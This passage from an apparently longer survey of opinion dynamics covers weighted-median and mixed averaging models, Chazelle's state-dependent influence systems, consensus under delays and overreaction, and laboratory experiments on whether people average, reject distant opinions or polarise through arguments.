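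The theorem covers only mirror-image starts, and without them the groups no longer agree on 0.5. If they start at 0.7 and 0.31 with b = 0.4, all opinions eventually go to 1. This happens because, when all agents hold the same opinion, each round raises its odds to the power 1 + b. A population that agrees on 0.51 therefore drifts to certainty without hearing any new arguments, which is hard to believe of most groups that mildly agree.

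The paper also applies the idea to recommendation algorithms, using a model in which each user owns red and blue books. One algorithm takes random walks from the user through the network of owners and books, then recommends the book they reach most often. With many books, this pushes even an unbiased user further towards the colour they already favour. Two algorithms that start from a random book the user owns have this effect only if the user is biased, meaning that their chance of accepting a red book equals the share of their books that are red.

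### Taking the median

Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, argue that the problem is the mean itself. With equal weights, the most distant opinion has the most influence. Someone who controls a single agent's opinion can shift the whole group's opinions as far as they like.

The weighted-median model makes a small change to what agents minimise. An agent that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to its neighbours' opinions moves to their weighted mean. If it minimises the weighted sum of plain distances instead, it moves to their *weighted median*, an opinion with at most half the weight below it and at most half above. If the opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1 with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.4. Changing the last opinion from 1 to 10 raises the mean to 3.2 but leaves the median at 0.4. If several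 opinions qualify as the median, the agent takes the one closest to its own. In the basic model, one randomly chosen agent updates at a time.

The median rule needs only an order among opinions, not distances between them, so it works even for policies ranked from mildest to strictest. It also protects a group against a faulty member. If ten thermometers update by this rule with equal weights and one jams at 1,000 degrees, the other nine stay within the range of their own readings.

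Mei and colleagues tested the rule on online guessing games in which groups of six people answered each question three times and saw everyone's answers after each round. The median of the group's second answers predicted a person's third answer with a typical error about half that of the mean. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the median, because six answers usually have two in the middle and the rule predicts that the people who gave them will not move, whereas the simple mean gives a person's own answer no extra weight.

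### Groups that never need to move

*Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) uses *cohesive sets* to explain when agents that take a median disagree. A set of agents is cohesive if each member gives at least half its weight to members of the set, counting itself. If all members hold the same opinion, that opinion is a median for each of them, and none of them ever changes its opinion.

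The two insular groups of 50 from an earlier section slowly reach agreement if their members take the mean. If they take the median and the members of each group start with the same opinion, the gap between the groups never closes, even if members give 0.49 of their weight to the other group instead of 0.01. On the ring where every agent gives 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour, any two neighbours form a cohesive set, because each gives 2/3 of its weight to the pair. Two neighbours with the same opinion therefore never change it, and the ring can settle with many different opinions.

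A united cohesive set can also grow. Any outsider that places more than half its weight on the set adopts the set's opinion, which may bring in further outsiders. If the set stops growing before it includes everyone, each remaining agent places at least half its weight on the other remaining agents. These agents then form another cohesive set and can hold a different opinion permanently.

Mei and colleagues prove that agents who take medians stop changing their opinions after finitely many updates with probability 1. A connected network doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In one simulation on a 30 by 30 grid, where agents gave equal weight to themselves and their adjacent neighbours, local clusters of opinion remained at the end. Any two-by-two block on such a grid is cohesive, meaning that each agent in it gives at least half its weight to the block, itself included. It is NP-hard to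 determine from the network whether lasting disagreement is certain, so no known method does it quickly for all large networks. *Modeling, Analysis, and Control of Continuous-Time Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2024) gives an exact network condition for consensus in continuous time.

The median accounts for some patterns that the mean does not. In the 2019 simulations, agreement became less likely as groups grew larger or more tightly clustered, whereas a connected group whose members take the mean, with some weight on their own opinions, agrees at any size. Extreme opinions also survived more easily among people on the margins of the network, because someone with only two or three contacts needs just one or two who share their opinion to make up half the weight.

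But the median rule describes compromise poorly. Someone who takes a median can only adopt an opinion that somebody held at the start. Two people who begin at 0 and 1 can never settle on 0.5, and if they weight both opinions equally, they never move. The rule also doesn't account for how far a minority's opinion is from the others or how good its reasons are, so a well-informed minority that gets less than half of each person's weight may change nobody's mind.

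Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects*, allow some compromise by mixing the median with a fixed anchor, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Agents also respond to the average opinion of groups such as a department or a club. The paper gives sufficient conditions for consensus when some agents have anchors and those anchors are identical.

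### Mixing mean-takers and median-takers

Real groups may contain both mean-takers and median-takers. *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Cheng and Mei, 2026) studies networks where each agent always uses one rule and keeps part of its current opinion at every update. The paper adapts the definition of a cohesive set so that each median-taker in the set must give at least half its weight to the set's members, while each mean-taker must give them all of its weight. The group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if every two such sets share a member.

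Every run settles, so it is enough to examine a settled group that still disagrees. An agent that takes a mean and holds the highest opinion would move down if it gave any weight to someone lower, so all its weight must go to others at the top. An agent at the top that takes a median needs only half its weight there. The agents at the top therefore form a set of the required kind, and so do the agents at the bottom. Conversely, if two separate sets of this kind exist, one can start near 0 and the other near 1. Members of each set never leave its starting range, so the two sets never agree.

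This also explains why mean-takers help consensus. If a median-taker becomes a mean-taker, any set that contains it must meet a stricter condition, so the switch can destroy such sets but never create one. The condition is stricter because a single contact outside the set is enough to draw a mean-taker away, while a median-taker can ignore any number of outsiders to whom it gives less than half its total weight.

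In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 form one community and agents 3, 4 and 5 form another. Each agent splits a share q of its weight evenly among the members of its own community, including itself, and the rest evenly among the members of the other.

| Agents who take the mean | Consensus from every start |
|---|---|
| none | if q is below 0.5 |
| agent 1 | for every q below 1 |
| agent 3 | if q is below 0.75 |
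| all five | for every q below 1 |

If an agent in the pair takes the mean, the smaller community breaks up, because agent 2 gives itself a weight of only q/2 and cannot keep a separate value alone. When the mean-taker is in the trio, agents 4 and 5 each give the two of them a combined weight of 2q/3, so together they can keep a separate value once q reaches 0.75. At q = 0.75, all 200 simulated runs reached agreement when agent 1 took the mean, and 129 did when agent 3 took it.

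Cheng and Mei also simulated networks of 100 agents for up to 100,000 rounds. When half of the agents took the mean and each agent had four contacts on average, mostly local, only 8 per cent of runs reached agreement. With eight contacts, 99 per cent did. On every type of network they tried, adding mean-takers raised the share of runs that reached agreement. In seven cases, however, a group reached agreement but the same group with ten more mean-takers had not done so by the end of the simulation.

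Agreement was rarest on tree-shaped networks, where only 18.5 per cent of runs reached it even with 90 mean-takers. In a tree, all the mean-takers on a branch may be connected to the rest of the network through one median-taker. If that median-taker gives at least half its weight to the branch, it forms a cohesive set with the branch and keeps outside opinions from reaching the mean-takers there.

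## Can averaging agents go on changing for ever?

Some groups in earlier sections never settled, including the two agents that swap states and the six agents with different confidence radii. Groups that meet Moreau's conditions of two-way links, self-weight and a minimum positive weight always settle.

Agents can go on changing for ever even if each always keeps some weight on itself. *Natural Algorithms and Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2012) gives an example in which agent 1 stays at 0 and agent 2 stays at 1. Agent 3 keeps 1/3 of its weight on itself and gives the rest to agent 2 in one round and to agent 1 in the next. If it starts at 1/4, it moves to 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, then back to 1/4, and so on for ever. Agents 1 and 2 never listen to agent 3. If each gave agent 3 even a small fixed weight whenever agent 3 listened to it, all three would end up agreeing.

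Chazelle fixes this schedule in advance, but a rule based on agent 3's state can also produce it. Suppose agent 3 listens to agent 2 when its own state is below 1/2 and to agent 1 otherwise. From any starting state between 0 and 1, agent 3 then approaches the same oscillation between 1/4 and 3/4.

### When the states decide who listens to whom

*Diffusive Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2015) studies all rules of this kind together. In a *diffusive influence system*, the current states determine who listens to whom, and each agent moves to a weighted average of the states it hears, including its own. Whether one agent hears another can depend on any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in the states. Examples include bounded confidence and a rule under which agents hear only others whose states are between 0.5 and 1 away from their own.

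The states always converge to a fixed point if every link runs both ways, but with one-way links the states may move in almost any way within the convex hull of their initial values.

These systems are broader than local adaptation, because a condition may depend on agents that the listener gives no weight. For example, an agent might listen to its neighbour only while some third agent is above 0.5. The more elaborate constructions below rely on such conditions, so they do not show that people or robots who know only their neighbours' states would behave the same way.

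### Counting in binary

Chazelle's counter has two fixed agents, at −1 and 2. The others start at 0 and move between 0 and 1. An agent moves from 0 to 1 by averaging equally with the agent at 2, and back to 0 by averaging equally with the agent at −1. Agent 3 moves in every round. Each later agent moves only when all the moving agents before it are above 0.5.

With four agents, the states of agents 4 and 3 are the digits of a binary number:

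| Round | Agent 4 | Agent 3 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group repeats every four rounds. With n agents it repeats every 2^(n−2) rounds, which is 1,024 rounds for 12 agents and over a billion for 32. Small errors do not disrupt the counter, because each move halves an agent's distance from the exact value of 0 or 1. The counter also works if the threshold is slightly above or below 0.5.

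### Chaos with four agents

A group may also keep changing without ever repeating itself. In Chazelle's 2012 example, agents 1 and 2 start on opposite sides of 0. In each round, the one farther from 0 moves to their midpoint while the other stays. In a tie, agent 2 moves. Agent 3 stays at 1. Agent 4 moves halfway towards agent 1 whenever agent 1 moves, and halfway towards agent 3 whenever agent 2 moves.

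If agent 1 starts at −0.4 and agent 2 at 1, their states become (−0.4, 0.3), (−0.05, 0.3), (−0.05, 0.125) and so on. The gap between them halves every round, so it converges to 0, although the order in which the agents move can be chaotic.

Let r be the share of the gap that lies above 0, here 1/1.4, or 5/7. If r is at least 1/2, agent 2 moves and r becomes 2r − 1. Otherwise agent 1 moves and r becomes 2r. Each round doubles r and drops the whole part, so the binary digits of r's starting value give the order of moves, with agent 2 moving at each 1 and agent 1 at each 0. The binary expansion of 5/7 is 0.101101101…, so the order repeats every three rounds, but if r is irrational, the order never repeats.

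An error in r also doubles every round, so two starting points that differ by one part in a million typically lead to different orders after about 20 rounds. The difference shows in agent 4, which ends each round in the lower or upper half of the interval from 0 to 1 depending on which agent has just moved. Agent 4 behaves like the agent in Acemoglu and colleagues' model that randomly meets stubborn agents at 0 and 1, although this system is deterministic.

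### Simulating a computer

Diffusive influence systems can also perform any computation that a computer program can. Chazelle starts from systems that multiply their state by one of several matrices, depending on the region the state is in. Researchers already knew that such systems can simulate any computer, but the matrices in these systems may contain negative or large entries, which averaging matrices cannot have.

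Chazelle removes these entries in three steps. Each agent with state x gets a partner at −x, so a weight of −0.3 on the agent becomes a weight of 0.3 on its partner. Chazelle then scales all the weights down by a common factor so that no row sums to more than 1, and gives any leftover weight to an agent fixed at 0. Finally, he adds an agent whose state shrinks by the same factor every round, to track the total scaling. Even if all the states shrink towards zero, dividing them by this agent's state still gives the result. The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding would soon wipe out such small numbers.

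The theorems for changing networks assume that agents keep making contact. When the agents' states determine the links, no general procedure can therefore decide whether a group will keep making contact.

### What a tiny random change does

Chaos and computation are rare among these systems. Chazelle proves that after a tiny random shift to the thresholds in the rules, the states converge to a repeating cycle with probability 1 from any starting state. For bounded confidence, the radius changes from 1 to 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random from an arbitrarily small interval. The starting states and weights stay the same.

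The proof compares two effects on a small region of starting states. Averaging shrinks the region, while a threshold that passes through it cuts it into pieces that then follow different rules. Chaos is possible only if the cutting never stops. After a random shift, the shrinking almost always outweighs the cutting, and the region ends up cycling through a fixed sequence of rules. The proof is difficult because averaging does not shrink the region in every direction. For instance, if all agents move up by the same amount, averaging preserves that change.

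Shifting the thresholds doesn't remove the chaos in the four-agent example. It only changes the point to which agents 1 and 2 converge, and the order of their moves stays just as irregular. The theorem therefore needs an extra rule with two parts:

- A link between two agents cannot appear or disappear while they are extremely close together.
- A link that has been absent for longer than some very long limit cannot return. Systems with two-way links do not need this part.

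In the example, once agents 1 and 2 are close enough, the rule fixes which of them listens to the other. The listening agent converges to the other, the order of moves stops changing, and agent 4 settles. Chazelle shows that the theorem fails without some rule of this kind, though a weaker one might be enough.

Chazelle's worry about social life, that people who never vary how they interact would recycle the same opinions in the same order, goes further than the theorem. A fixed point counts as a cycle of length 1, so the theorem does not show how often groups keep changing. A cycle can also be too long for anyone to notice, as in the counter with 32 agents. The random change happens only once, before the run, whereas people and sensors face new disturbances all the time.

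### Why old information causes overshoot

The continuous-time equation with fixed rates always settles if agents react to current states. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, considered agents that react to old ones:

dx/dt = −L x(t − τ).

Each agent compares its own state with its neighbours' states as all of them stood a time τ ago. If the network is connected and the rates are symmetric, the group agrees on the mean of the starting states exactly when

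τ < π/(2λ_n),

where λ_n is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian L.

Two agents who respond to each other at rate 1/2 have λ_n = 1, so the limit on the delay is π/2, or about 1.57. Suppose they have been at 0 and 1 for some time when they start to adjust, with a delay of 1. For the first time unit each responds to the old gap of 1, so they approach at constant speed and meet at 0.5. They are still responding to earlier gaps, so they pass each other, and at time 2 they stand at 0.75 and 0.25. They then turn back, because they are now responding to the moment when they met, and overshoot again, this time to a gap of about 0.24. Each overshoot is slightly less than half the one before, so they eventually agree.

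With a delay of 2, the agents keep moving in the same direction for longer before turning back. At time 3 their states are 1.25 and −0.25, farther apart than at the start, and the swings keep growing. The agents have also left the convex hull of their starting states, which plain averaging never allows. This can happen because each agent adds a correction based on its own old state to its current state, so it is no longer taking an average.

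When the delay is exactly at the limit, the gap oscillates for ever, and each agent sees it as it was a quarter of a cycle earlier. *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes that the oscillation has frequency λ_n, and that scaling down the weights enough makes any given delay tolerable but slows agreement.

With a rate of 1 on every link, the delay limit is about 0.39 for a ring of 100 agents, where λ_n is 4, and about 0.016 for a complete network of 100, where λ_n is 100. Extra links therefore speed up agreement but make it more vulnerable to delay. Even if we scale the rates so that both networks tolerate the same delay, the complete network's algebraic connectivity is about 1,000 times as large as the ring's.

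*The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) uses the largest eigenvalue to guarantee consensus even when the engineer doesn't know the network. No eigenvalue of L exceeds twice the largest total rate of any agent, so agents on any connected network with symmetric rates reach consensus if the delay is below π/4 divided by that total rate.

### When only the neighbours' states are old

The outcome changes if agents know their own current state and only the news from others is late. Atay (2016), in *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes*, calls this a propagation delay, as opposed to the processing delay above. A driver's reaction time is a processing delay, because it applies to the whole comparison between the driver's speed and that of the car in front. A radio message that takes time to arrive causes a propagation delay:

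dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t)).

Atay proves that the group then reaches consensus for any delay, under the same network condition as with no delay. Each agent moves from its current state towards states that others recently held, so it never leaves the range that the group covered during the last τ time units. The two agents can still pass each other, but their swings always die out, though sometimes slowly. With a delay of 10, the swings take about 65 time units to halve, while without a delay the gap halves in 0.7 time units.

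A propagation delay can also change the agreed value. Suppose the three thermometers are on a line with a rate of 1 on each link, and each held its starting reading before the run began. Without a delay, readings of 20, 20 and 21 lead to the mean, 20.33. With a propagation delay of 1, the influences become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the group agrees on 20.29. In general, a delay of τ multiplies an agent's influence by 1 + τd, where d is the agent's total rate, and the influences are then rescaled to sum to 1. The middle agent gains influence because it has the highest total rate. A processing delay preserves the mean exactly, but on this line it must stay below about 0.52 for the group to reach agreement.

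*Time-delayed opinion dynamics with leader-follower interactions* (Choi, Cicolani and Pignotti, 2025) extends the result to weights that depend on the opinions. A few leaders influence everyone but listen only to one another, and a larger group of followers listens to both. Opinions from leaders and from followers may arrive with different delays. The spread of opinions shrinks exponentially however long the delays are, at a rate that does not depend on the number of agents, and the same holds for infinitely many followers described by a density. The theorem requires the weights to be positive at every distance, so it does not cover a sharp confidence limit, which could split the group even without a delay.

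### Agents that react to their own past

Crane (2026), in *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studies agents that respond to a moving average of their own past states. One application is a formation of six drones at the corners of an octahedron, where a drone's state is its displacement along one axis from its assigned place. Three forces act on it:

- a direct pull back to its place;
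- a pull of strength α against its average displacement over the last time unit;
- a push against the displacement of its four neighbours.

Here consensus means that every drone is in its place. Crane proves that this state is stable below a threshold in α, about 6.01 for the chosen settings, and that regular oscillations branch off at the threshold. Each drone's moving average lags behind its position, so when the drone returns to its place, the average still reflects the earlier displacement and the pull carries the drone past. If α is large enough, the overshoot sustains itself, with a period of about 1.8 time units near the threshold.

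In simulations, the drones settled into several patterns, depending on how an initial push displaced them. In one, four drones swung together while the other two swung the opposite way with twice the amplitude. In another, two drones opposite each other stayed still while the remaining pairs swung against each other. Crane suggests using such motion for scanning or evasion, since lowering α returns the drones to their places.

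The drones in this model push against their neighbours' displacements instead of following them, so it is not plain averaging. Without the pull towards fixed places, nothing would make them agree. The model does show that memory can break up a stable agreement with no outside disturbance. Similarly, in Crane's simulations of eight linked asset markets, whose traders react to past prices and trends, four markets boom while the other four crash, and then the two groups swap.

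### Agents that overreact

Agents can overshoot without any delay or memory if they move too far in each round. Kumar and Yao (2026), in *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, use the term *dynamic polarisation* for two camps that keep swapping sides. Let y_i be the difference between agent i's opinion and the mean opinion of its neighbours. The rule is

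x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) − γ y_i + γ a y_i³,

where γ is the agent's *reactivity* and a sets the strength of the cubic term.

Without the cubic term, an agent with γ = 1 moves exactly to its neighbours' mean. With a larger γ it moves past the mean, which amounts to giving its own state a negative weight of 1 − γ. On a complete network of N agents, each round multiplies disagreement by 1 − γN/(N − 1). Agreement is therefore stable only if

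γ < 2(N − 1)/N.

The limit is 1 for two agents, and at that value they swap states for ever. For 58 agents, the limit is about 1.97.

Above the limit, agents overreact, and under the linear rule the resulting swings grow without bound. The cubic term weakens the pull as disagreement grows, which can hold the swings at a fixed size. For γ between 2(N − 1)/N and 3(N − 1)/N, Kumar and Yao prove that two equal camps can exchange positions every round, and that the group returns to this cycle after a small disturbance. With 58 agents, γ = 2.4 and a = 0.6, each camp alternates between about 0.54 above and 0.54 below the mean. Small changes to the weights make the camps' swings unequal but do not end the cycle.

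The limit works only for moderate disagreement. Once an agent is more than 1/√a (here about 1.29) from its neighbours' mean, the cubic term outweighs the pull towards the mean and drives the agent away. Kumar and Yao report a simulation with these settings that starts from opinions between −4 and 4. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because an agent at 4 whose neighbours average 0 would jump to about 87 in one round.

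Holding a single agent at a chosen opinion cannot make agreement stable under this rule. They propose holding some agents this way to restore agreement and conclude that one is enough, and in their simulations the oscillation does die out. But their proof assumes that all the other agents already share one opinion. Suppose instead that the whole group is at the chosen opinion except for two free agents, one slightly above it and the other equally far below. Holding a third agent fixed has no effect on the difference between these two, which the rule multiplies by about −1.44 every round at γ = 2.4. Lowering everyone's reactivity below 1.97 does make agreement stable.

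## Do people average?

Researchers usually test whether people average by showing someone another person's opinion and recording how their own opinion changes. People who change their opinion mostly move towards the other person's, but more than half don't move after any single exposure.

### Averaging or reasoning?

People who repeatedly average their neighbours' views count the same information many times, whereas Bayesians would work out which of those views contained anything new. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested both accounts in networks of seven people. Each participant received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true and made a guess. In every later round, they saw their neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again. The participants were 665 Indian villagers and 350 students at a university in Mexico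 City.

When guesses are yes or no, averaging becomes majority rule. An averager adopts the most common guess among its own and its neighbours', and keeps its own in a tie. A majority of equally weighted yes-or-no guesses is also their median, so groups can get stuck as cohesive sets do in the median model. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a *clan*, defined as two or more people who each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose three friends are all linked to one another and each has two other contacts. If all three guess wrongly, each sees three wrong guesses, including their own, and at most two right ones, so none of them ever changes. With clues that are right 70 per cent of the time, all three start out wrong in 2.7 per cent of cases.

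The experiment looked for four kinds of behaviour that averaging allows and Bayesian reasoning does not:

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a clan's wrong guess when Bayesians would change | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failing to copy a neighbour who sees everything one sees, and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Still responding to neighbours after learning which way most clues pointed | 94.5% | 60.0% |
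| Responding to a neighbour who sees nothing one can't see oneself | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The first two are evidence against Bayesian reasoning only if everyone reasons that way and knows that the others do. The last two are mistakes for any Bayesian, whatever the neighbours are like.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated the share of Bayesians at 10 per cent among the villagers and 50 per cent among the students. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could be zero and the students' could be anywhere from about 15 to 85 per cent. The estimates also leave out the rest of a record once someone makes a guess that is impossible under the model, because the model's Bayesians don't allow for other people's mistakes. Allowing for mistakes with seven people would have taken an estimated 377 million years of computing. Education may explain the difference between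 the two samples, but they also differed in country and year.

How people communicate matters as much as how they reason. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in large networks where each person has at most a fixed number of contacts, people who average and pass on exact numbers learn the truth. People who follow the majority and pass on only a yes or no may not, and a lasting share of them stays wrong if small clans make up a fixed share of the network.

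### What one exposure does

Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, measured how people respond to a single numerical opinion. They asked 85 students in Argentina 20 factual questions, and the students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. The students then saw each question again with a reference answer, and could revise both their answer and their confidence. For half the questions, the researchers presented the reference answer as one earlier participant's and gave that person's confidence. For the other half, they presented it as a group's average. In fact, a computer drew every reference answer at random from within 20 per cent of the correct value.

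| Response | One person's answer | A group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer | 61% | 53% |
| Compromised | 25% | 38% |
| Adopted the reference | 14% | 9% |

The few people who moved away from the reference count as keeping their answer, and the few who overshot it count as adopting it. Those who compromised moved about 60 per cent of the way on average. The mean shift across everyone was therefore about 30 per cent of the distance in both cases. An averaging model with a weight of 0.3 on the other opinion would predict this mean correctly but describe few individual responses.

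Relative confidence strongly predicted how people responded. According to Chacoma and Zanette's fitted curves, when both people are equally confident, about two thirds keep their own answer and 8 per cent adopt the other person's. When their own confidence is 0 and the other person's is 5, 10 per cent keep their answer and 62 per cent adopt the other's.

Confidence stayed the same in 71 per cent of cases, rose in 26 per cent and fell in 3 per cent. These changes were almost uncorrelated with how far people had moved or how far they were from the reference answer. Seeing another answer seems to have made some people surer whether or not it agreed with theirs. Participants interpreted the 0-to-5 scale for themselves, however, which could hide a real relationship.

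### Is there a confidence radius?

Under bounded confidence, people should ignore opinions far from their own. Chacoma and Zanette found that the initial distance between a person's answer and the reference answer hardly affected whether they kept their own, compromised or adopted the reference. But because every reference answer was close to the truth, the people farthest from it were also the most wrong. They may have been more willing to change their answers for that reason, which would hide a confidence radius if one existed.

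Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, avoided this problem by using opinion questions with no correct answer. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion, and answered again. The shift towards the other person grew with the disagreement, averaging about 2 points at a distance of 20 and 13 points at a distance of 60 on their fitted curve. It did not fall back to zero at large distances, as it would have with a confidence radius.

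Distance did matter in the online game reported in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022). The 257 players played 3,760 games in which they had to find a hidden dot. A blue circle stood for the player's own opinion and had an 80 per cent chance of containing the dot. A red circle stood for someone else's opinion, and a traffic light showed whether that circle was reliable 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time. The player then drew a new circle.

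When the two circles overlapped and the red one was reliable at least half the time, players blended them roughly as a Bayesian model predicted, though individual answers varied widely. When the circles were farther apart, players tended to stay with blue, switch to red or draw something in between. Under the model, they should have ignored a distant red circle, but they moved 44 per cent of the way to it on average when its reliability was 80 per cent, and 13 per cent when it was 20 per cent. Trust in the source therefore mattered even at a distance, and there was no fixed cut-off. But the blue circle may be a poor stand-in for a belief someone has held for years.

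### Do people move away from those they dislike?

In their second experiment, Takács and colleagues tried to provoke repulsion by making people dislike each other. The 100 usable participants met in anonymous pairs. Before seeing their partner's opinion, participants in one treatment could learn that the partner studied a different subject, had defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma or had sent a selfish message. Defection lowered the average liking score by 18 points out of 100, and the selfish message lowered it by 12.

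| Response to the partner's opinion | No attempt to create dislike | Dislike treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards it | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not move | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The difference in movement away was not statistically significant. People who moved away from their partner had also started closer to them than people who moved towards them (an average distance of 17 versus 38 in the dislike treatment). If large disagreements repelled people, those who moved away would have started further apart. Someone who already agrees with their partner can only stay or move away, so small random changes in people's answers probably account for part of this movement. Large disagreements did make people like their partner less, but disliking a partner did not push their opinions away.

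Takács and colleagues warn that anonymous contact through a computer may suppress the emotions that cause rejection elsewhere. They also did not tell participants that a partner belonged to a rival group. The game by Adams and colleagues, which did not involve dislike, gave a similar result. In the 1,794 games where the circles were far apart, players moved more than 50 pixels away from the red circle only 17 times.

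*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) looked for repulsion where it seemed most likely, among politically interested people recruited on Facebook. In the first of its two studies, 199 Dutch participants gave their views on development aid and on tax deals for multinationals, read a short argument, and gave their views again. The study fitted the rule

shift = α d − β d²,

where d is the distance to the argument on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0 this is plain averaging. A positive β weakens influence as distance grows, and if β is larger than α, influence turns into repulsion beyond d = α/β.

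The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 0.26 for β. The predicted shift is largest at a distance of 0.4, where it is about 4 points out of 100. It becomes repulsion beyond a distance of about 0.8, and at a distance of 1 the reader is predicted to move about 5 points away. The evidence for repulsion is weak, because the uncertainty around β is more than half the size of the estimate and the rule fitted the data no better than a simpler one without the distance term.

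The wording of an argument had a clearer effect. Right-wing readers tended to move away from arguments phrased in terms of harm and fairness, which appeal more to the left, whatever the initial distance. When some of the participants answered again a week later, this effect had disappeared, although the arguments' overall influence seemed to have grown. In the second study, 272 people read statements written by participants in the first. The readers' opinions changed no more than those of a control group that read nothing, so the pattern did not replicate with real people's arguments.

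### Would less personalisation reduce polarisation?

Some critics blame social media for showing users mainly views they already hold. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2017 that showing people the opposite perspective deepens polarisation. *Polarization on Social Media* uses a simulation to show that either side could be right, depending on when repulsion starts. Each of 50 agents hears only from the agents whose opinions are closest to its own, its "filter bubble", and more personalisation makes the bubble smaller.

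If moderate disagreement is enough to repel agents, large bubbles split the population into two extreme camps, because agents often meet others who push them away. Small bubbles prevent most of these meetings. If only extreme disagreement repels agents, large bubbles bring the population together, because almost every meeting between agents who differ pulls them closer.

With the estimates from the first study, the simulation falls into the second case. Over 10,000 runs, polarisation fell as the bubbles grew, because meetings beyond the threshold are rare. If opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 4 per cent of random pairs are more than 0.8 apart.

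This result depends on the starting opinions, which were random in the simulation. If a population had already split into camps at 0.05 and 0.95, people from opposite camps would differ by more than the threshold, and their meetings would on average push them slightly further apart. The simulation also relies on the first study's estimates, which the second did not confirm. Its result is therefore a reason to doubt that mixing people must backfire, but not a forecast for any particular platform.

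### Polarising through arguments

If people seldom repel one another, something else must explain how groups move apart. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, propose that people exchange arguments as well as opinions. In their model, an agent's opinion is the average of the arguments it remembers, where each argument for a proposal counts as 1 and each argument against as −1. When two agents meet, one learns an argument from the other and forgets its oldest one.

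Two agents who each remember four arguments for and two against both hold an opinion of 0.33. If each gives the other a new argument in favour and forgets one against, both move to 0.67. They still agree, but both are more extreme. Plain averaging can't produce this shift, since the average of two equal opinions is the same opinion.

Exchanging arguments can split a population if agents mostly meet others who think like them. Mäs and Flache simulated 100 agents who all started out neutral but remembered different arguments, and the agents ended up in two camps at opposite extremes. The preference for similar partners has to be strong for this to happen. In groups of 20, weak preferences always led to consensus, because occasional meetings with the other side spread counter-arguments.

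Mäs and Flache used the order of meetings to distinguish between three explanations. Groups of eight people discussed where to build a leisure centre between two towns, A and B. Half of each group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received the reverse. Everyone first met the three people on their own side and then the four on the other. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments, and some both. The researchers measured polarisation by how much the distances between pairs of opinions varied, which is greatest when opinions form two tight camps far apart.

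| | Meetings with own side | Meetings with other side |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging predicts | no change | falls |
| Averaging with repulsion predicts | no change | rises |
| Exchange of arguments predicts | rises | falls |
| Observed, opinions only | −0.2 per meeting (not significant) | −1.0 |
| Observed, arguments only | +1.7 | −2.8 |
| Observed, both | +1.9 | −2.7 |

When people exchanged arguments, they polarised in discussions with their own side and converged in discussions with the other side. No condition produced repulsion. When people saw only each other's opinions, the results matched averaging.

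The design made polarisation easy to produce. Everyone on a side had received the same argument for the other town, so in the early meetings any new argument had to support the side's existing view. Real discussions may not be so one-sided. Mäs and Flache excluded 6 of their 18 sessions because too many participants did not start out favouring the town they were meant to, which left 96 people in total, with four groups in each condition. The experiment shows that arguments can polarise people who already agree, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

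### Influence in small groups

The model with stubbornness needs a weight for every pair of people. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and Bullo measured these weights directly in *Group dynamics on multidimensional object threat appraisals* (2021). According to Adams and colleagues, groups discussed how threatening certain objects were, and each member then received 100 chips. Members gave chips to the others based on how much each had convinced them, and kept chips if the group had not convinced them.

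Measured weights make the model much easier to refute. Suppose two people start at 0 and 1, the first keeps 40 chips and the second keeps 70. If each person's stubbornness equals their weight on themselves, as Friedkin and Johnsen often require, the model predicts that they will end at about 0.44 and 0.94. Any other outcome counts against it, whereas stubbornness levels chosen after the discussion could fit almost any outcome. However, members share out the chips after the discussion, when they already know whether they changed their minds, so the weights may partly describe the outcome they are meant to explain.

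Gabbay (2019), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, reports a case that averaging with symmetric weights can't explain. In each of 198 groups, three people who favoured the same team in an American football game discussed online how much to bet on it, from $0 to $7. Each group started with one low bet, one middle bet of $3 or $4 and one high bet, and 169 groups agreed on a single amount. If the members had influenced one another equally, that amount would have been close to the mean of their starting bets. Groups betting on the favourite agreed on more than the mean, especially if their starting bets were far apart or all three members could talk to one another. Groups betting on the underdog showed no such shift.

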